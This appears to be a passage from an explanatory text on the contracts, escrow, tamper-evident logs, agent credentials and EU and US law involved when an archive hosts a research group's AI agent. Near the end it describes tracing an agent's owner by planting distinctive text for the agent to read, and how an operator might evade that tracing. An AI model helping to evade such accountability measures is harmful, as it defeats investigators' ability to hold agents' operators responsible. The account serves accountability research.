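Neither a TEE nor attestation can make the archive finish the job and deliver the files. The group can at most arrange the payment so that the archive gains nothing if it delivers nothing, and keep records that show who failed to do what.

### Why two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange

Suppose the archive charges $500 for the film job. Preparing the reels and running the agent costs $100, including $6 for GPU time, and checking each of the 400 stills costs $1. Whether the group pays first or the archive delivers first, the other side can keep both the money and the files.

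A *fair exchange* gives each side what the other owes it, or gives neither side anything. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, set three requirements for a procedure that achieves this:

- *Effectiveness.* If both sides follow the procedure, want to complete the exchange and offer what they described, each gets the other's item.
- *Termination.* A side that follows the procedure eventually finds out whether the exchange succeeded or failed.
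- *Fairness.* If one side cheats or offers the wrong item, no honest side loses anything valuable.

In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot meet all three requirements on their own. Their proof assumes that a fair procedure exists and derives a contradiction. For the film job, it goes like this:

1. The two sides exchange messages in rounds. Since the procedure ends, there must be a round in which the group first has enough information to open the files. Say this is round 10.
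2. The archive distrusts the group, so it takes part in round 10 only if it could already collect the payment after some earlier round, say round 9.
3. After round 9, then, the archive can collect the payment but the group cannot open the files.
4. If the archive stops there, it has both, so the procedure was not fair after all.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that a fair exchange needs a participant that everyone trusts from the start, even in a network with strict time limits on messages.

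The proof assumes that there is no third party and that nobody can usefully split the items. Each practical remedy drops one of these assumptions. None of them makes the archive do the work, because an exchange also counts as fair if neither side gets anything, in which case the group would keep its $500 but have no report.

### Escrow and third parties that step in only for disputes

In *escrow*, a third party holds the payment until the archive has delivered. It could also receive the files, check them and pass them on, but then it would handle the archive's footage in every job. An *optimistic* protocol, a kind that the cryptographer Asokan and others developed in the 1990s, calls on the third party only if something goes wrong. One of the designs that Pagnia and colleagues describe would work as follows in the film job:

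1. The archive encrypts the released files with a new key. It then encrypts that key so that only the escrow company can read it, signs the whole package with a description of the files and the price, and sends it to the group.
2. The group checks the signature and pays.
3. The archive sends the key.
4. If no key arrives, the group sends the escrow company the signed package and proof of payment. The company recovers the key and gives it to the group.

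If the archive put a false key in the package, the escrow company cannot open the files, but the archive's signature proves that it cheated. The group can compare the opened files with the output manifest to confirm that its agent made them. The group cannot check the report's quality beforehand, and the escrow company cannot judge it unless the contract defines quality precisely.

Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, proved that in any fair and timely contract-signing protocol of this kind, a signer that waits before calling on the third party gives the other signer an advantage. For example, if the archive has signed an offer to run the job and is waiting for the group's signature, the group can use that time to look for a cheaper host.

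The third party also has to be trustworthy and available. Both sides could trust a TEE on the archive's machine, since they can inspect its program and verify that it is running. But the archive can switch it off, so its availability is not guaranteed. The escrow service therefore has to run somewhere that neither side controls.

### Small stages and deposits

The two sides can also split the exchange into stages. If the archive releases the files in ten batches and the group pays $50 after each, neither side risks losing more than about $50 at any step. But a $2 bank fee per payment would add $20 to the cost, and staging works only if each batch is useful alone, as forty stills are but half a report may not be.

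Once the group has the last batch, it has no selfish reason to pay for it. An archive that expects this will withhold that batch. The group then has no reason to pay for the ninth batch either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier batch. In practice, the hope of future business often prevents this, and a deposit can too.

A deposit deters cheating if the chance of losing it, multiplied by its size, exceeds what the cheater would gain. Suppose the archive could earn $600 by keeping and selling the 12 best stills. The group would almost certainly notice that they were missing, so a $1,000 deposit would be enough if the escrow company could tell that the archive had no right to keep them. Secret copying is much harder to deter. If the group would discover only one copy in a hundred, as in the earlier example of the $5,000 model, the deposit would have to exceed $500,000.

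Pagnia and colleagues rank remedies by how they restore fairness. They rank a system that automatically delivers the item to the injured side above one that automatically pays compensation, and both above a lawsuit. If the archive switches the machine off before the agent has written its report, no third party can supply the report, so the group can get only compensation. Unlike delivery, compensation also carries the risk that a dishonest group receives the files, denies it and claims the money as well.

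### Who pays when files are missing

The contract could divide the costs like this, with each side's deposit held in escrow:

| What happens | The group pays | The archive pays |
|---|---|---|
| The archive refuses 12 stills on agreed grounds | $500 | Nothing |
| The archive refuses 12 stills on other grounds | $488 | $720 |
| Twelve stills never arrive, and the archive gives no decision | $488 | $720 |
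| Twelve stills stay on hold because of a serious risk that the contract did not foresee | $488 | Nothing |
| The archive delivers nothing | Nothing | Its $1,000 deposit |
| The agent fails through its own fault and produces nothing | $100 | Nothing |

The group pays in full when the archive refuses a still on agreed grounds, because the archive's staff have done the checking and the group knew the rule. The archive therefore earns the same whether it releases a still or properly refuses it. If it were paid only for released stills, it would have a reason to let doubtful ones through.

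If the archive withholds a still without a proper ground, it loses the $1 checking fee and pays $60 in compensation, which is more than the $50 it could get by selling the still. The same applies if the archive doesn't respond, because otherwise it would do better to say nothing. When an unforeseen risk keeps a still on hold, neither side has broken the contract, so the archive loses its fee but pays no compensation.

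The group should also post a deposit to cover any damage its agent does to the archive's systems. Somebody then has to decide which row of the table applies, which requires records that both sides accept.

### Records that neither side can quietly change

The archive can log its decisions in a *hash chain*, where each entry includes the hash of the one before, as in the record of the agent's steps. Suppose entry 40 records that the archive refused a still, and the archive later edits the entry to state that a disk fault destroyed the still. The hash of entry 40 then no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

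The archive could get around this by recalculating every later entry, so it has to regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as the group or an *outside ledger*, a public list that accepts additions but no changes. If the archive shares a hash every ten minutes, it can secretly rewrite at most the entries from the last ten minutes. A shared ledger also stops the archive from showing one version of the log to the group and another to the escrow company.

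Log entries may describe footage that the group is not allowed to see. The archive can avoid disclosing the whole log by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, it needs to reveal only that entry and about 20 hashes.

For the film job, each entry should contain:

- the job's number and the party the agent works for
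- the exact action requested, or the hash of the file concerned
- the version of the policy in force
- the decision, who or what made it, and the grounds
- the time and the entry's place in the sequence
- the hash of the previous entry and a signature

The policy version matters because the archive may add a name to its no-consent list during the job, so a still that was acceptable at 10:00 may be forbidden at 11:00.

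Even a perfect chain cannot show that an entry was true when the archive wrote it, or that the log is complete. For example, the log will contain no entry for a technician carrying a reel out of the building.

The recorded times also need outside evidence. If the ledger received an entry's hash at noon, the entry existed by noon. If the entry also contains a random number that the ledger published at 11:50, nobody can have written it before then. The entry must therefore date from between 11:50 and noon, whatever the archive's clock showed.

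A log of sent files does not prove that they arrived. Pagnia and colleagues point out that only the receiver knows when an item arrived, and that the receiver cannot prove it was late. If the group needs the report by Friday, the contract can define delivery as the report's arrival at the escrow company's server, where a neutral party records the time.

A court might not accept such records. Pagnia and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear in most countries what proof of correct behaviour in an exchange would count as evidence. The two sides can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in the contract which records will settle a dispute.

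### Who answers for the workload

A record that names only "agent 7" does not help the archive claim for damage. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a signed credential that ties an agent to the person who sent it. The credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, and information about the user. A service that receives it can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what the agent may do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let people give an app access to their calendar without handing over a password.

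The credential can also state what the agent cannot do. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use the whole record, but the agent reads only text and misses a specialist's video. If the credential had stated this limit, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

For the film job, the credential would include the research group's name, the measurement of the agent's software, the agreed reels and an expiry date. The archive should check the credential at admission, when little would be lost by refusing the job. The credential shows who is responsible, but not that the agent will behave or that the group can pay.

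An outsider harmed by an agent usually has no such credential, and cannot tell which account is behind the agent's calls to its model. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find out:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive text where the agent will read it. This could be an invented reference number in a customer-support message.
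2. The agent passes the text to its model.
3. The body sends the text and a narrow time window to the model company.
4. The company searches its logs, which record the input, output, time, session and account for each call, and finds the matching account.

An operator who wants to avoid detection could rewrite incoming text before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore put the signal in features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so removing them makes the agent worse at its job. They report that simple codes gave near-perfect detection when the operator was not trying to avoid it, and that the signals based on task features still worked after the text was rewritten.

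The method relies on the model company to search honestly, and it does not cover agents whose operators run their own models. The film agent is similar because its model runs at the archive and no outside company logs its calls. If the agent caused harm elsewhere, investigators would have to start from the archive's admission records.

### When the host delegates further

Suppose the archive rents its GPU machine from a cloud company. The group has a contract with the archive, the archive has one with the cloud company, and the group may not know that the cloud company is involved. If the cloud company loses the files, each of the other two could blame a party it has no power over.

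Limits on a task can also get lost as agents pass instructions along. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a chain may pass on any request that breaks no obvious rule, so a misunderstanding spreads unquestioned. For example, the archive's scheduling agent might ask the cloud company's agent to "copy all frames that show traders". The request looks harmless, but the archive may have promised that frames with recognisable faces would stay in the building. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that can recognise such ambiguity and ask a person.

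To keep the chain accountable, each party should pass on no more permission than it received, sign what it passes on, and be responsible to the party before it for the actions of every party after it. The group can then claim against the archive, and the archive against the cloud company. The group should also have the right to refuse a new link, since every link adds staff who might copy the group's model.

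### European law on hosting

Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a host is not liable for illegal content it stores for customers as long as it does not know about the content and, once it does, acts quickly to remove it or block access. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity.

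Under these rules, a host that never inspects what it holds is less likely to acquire the knowledge that obliges it to act. But once somebody reports a file, the host must be able to find and block it, so it needs a hold or at least a way to withdraw access. The act reduces the incentive to avoid inspection, because a host does not lose its protection merely by investigating voluntarily, in good faith and with care.

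A host that gets more involved in what it hosts takes on more legal risk. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that, under the older directive on electronic commerce, courts asked whether a service had played a neutral or an active role. In *To Host or Not to Host*, van de Kerkhof writes that most lawyers read the new act as leaving the exemption for hosts unchanged, but thinks the exemption now seems to be widening for hosts with sophisticated moderation.

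A company that rents out sandboxes and stores whatever its customers' agents produce probably resembles an ordinary host. The film archive owns the footage and its staff choose which stills to release, so it is probably not like an ordinary host and should assume that it is responsible for what it releases.

### Personal data

European data protection law discourages inspection more strongly. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital sends an agent and its patients' records to a cloud company, the hospital is normally the controller and the cloud company the processor.

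The processor may use the data only on the controller's instructions, unless European or national law requires otherwise. If it reads the agent's reports for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use under the regulation and takes on a controller's duties. A host that wants to inspect outputs should therefore specify in the contract what it will inspect, how and why.

But a processor also has to keep the data secure. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *What are the duties of the processor?* (2019), a checklist for a parallel law covering the EU's own institutions, includes helping the controller with security and with notifying data breaches. A host cannot do that if it records nothing. It can often record connections, file sizes and hashes without reading the patients' records, so such a log is easier to justify than a copy of every file.

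The regulation also covers chains of processors. A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a processor needs the controller's written permission before it brings in another. If the second processor fails in its duties, the first remains fully liable to the controller, much as in the rules above for the archive and its cloud company.

The film job fits these roles less neatly. The archive decides what happens to its footage, but the group decides what to search for, so both might count as controllers. They should agree in advance which of them will respond if someone recognises herself in a still and objects.

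### American chips and remote customers

Since 19 November 2026, some hosts have also needed to know who ultimately owns their customers. US export rules already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country's data centre. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that US officials concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export.

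The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a broker. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers on that scale.

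"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832 units, so the threshold is roughly 758 H100s. Operators have to add up the capacity of data centres that work together as a single system. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier services are contestable.

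The film archive has only one GPU and is far below the threshold, but a large cloud company has to investigate its customers' direct and indirect owners. It also has to know how much capacity each group of related customers can use, so it now needs its resource records for legal as well as commercial purposes.

Most of this concerns the customer's identity and the amount of computing, which the host can check without reading the outputs. But a host needs some evidence of what the workload does to rely on the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. If the customer runs a secret model in a TEE and encrypts its outputs, the host could ask for an attested description of the program or an independent inspection. Without either, the host would be safer applying for a licence or keeping that customer below the threshold.
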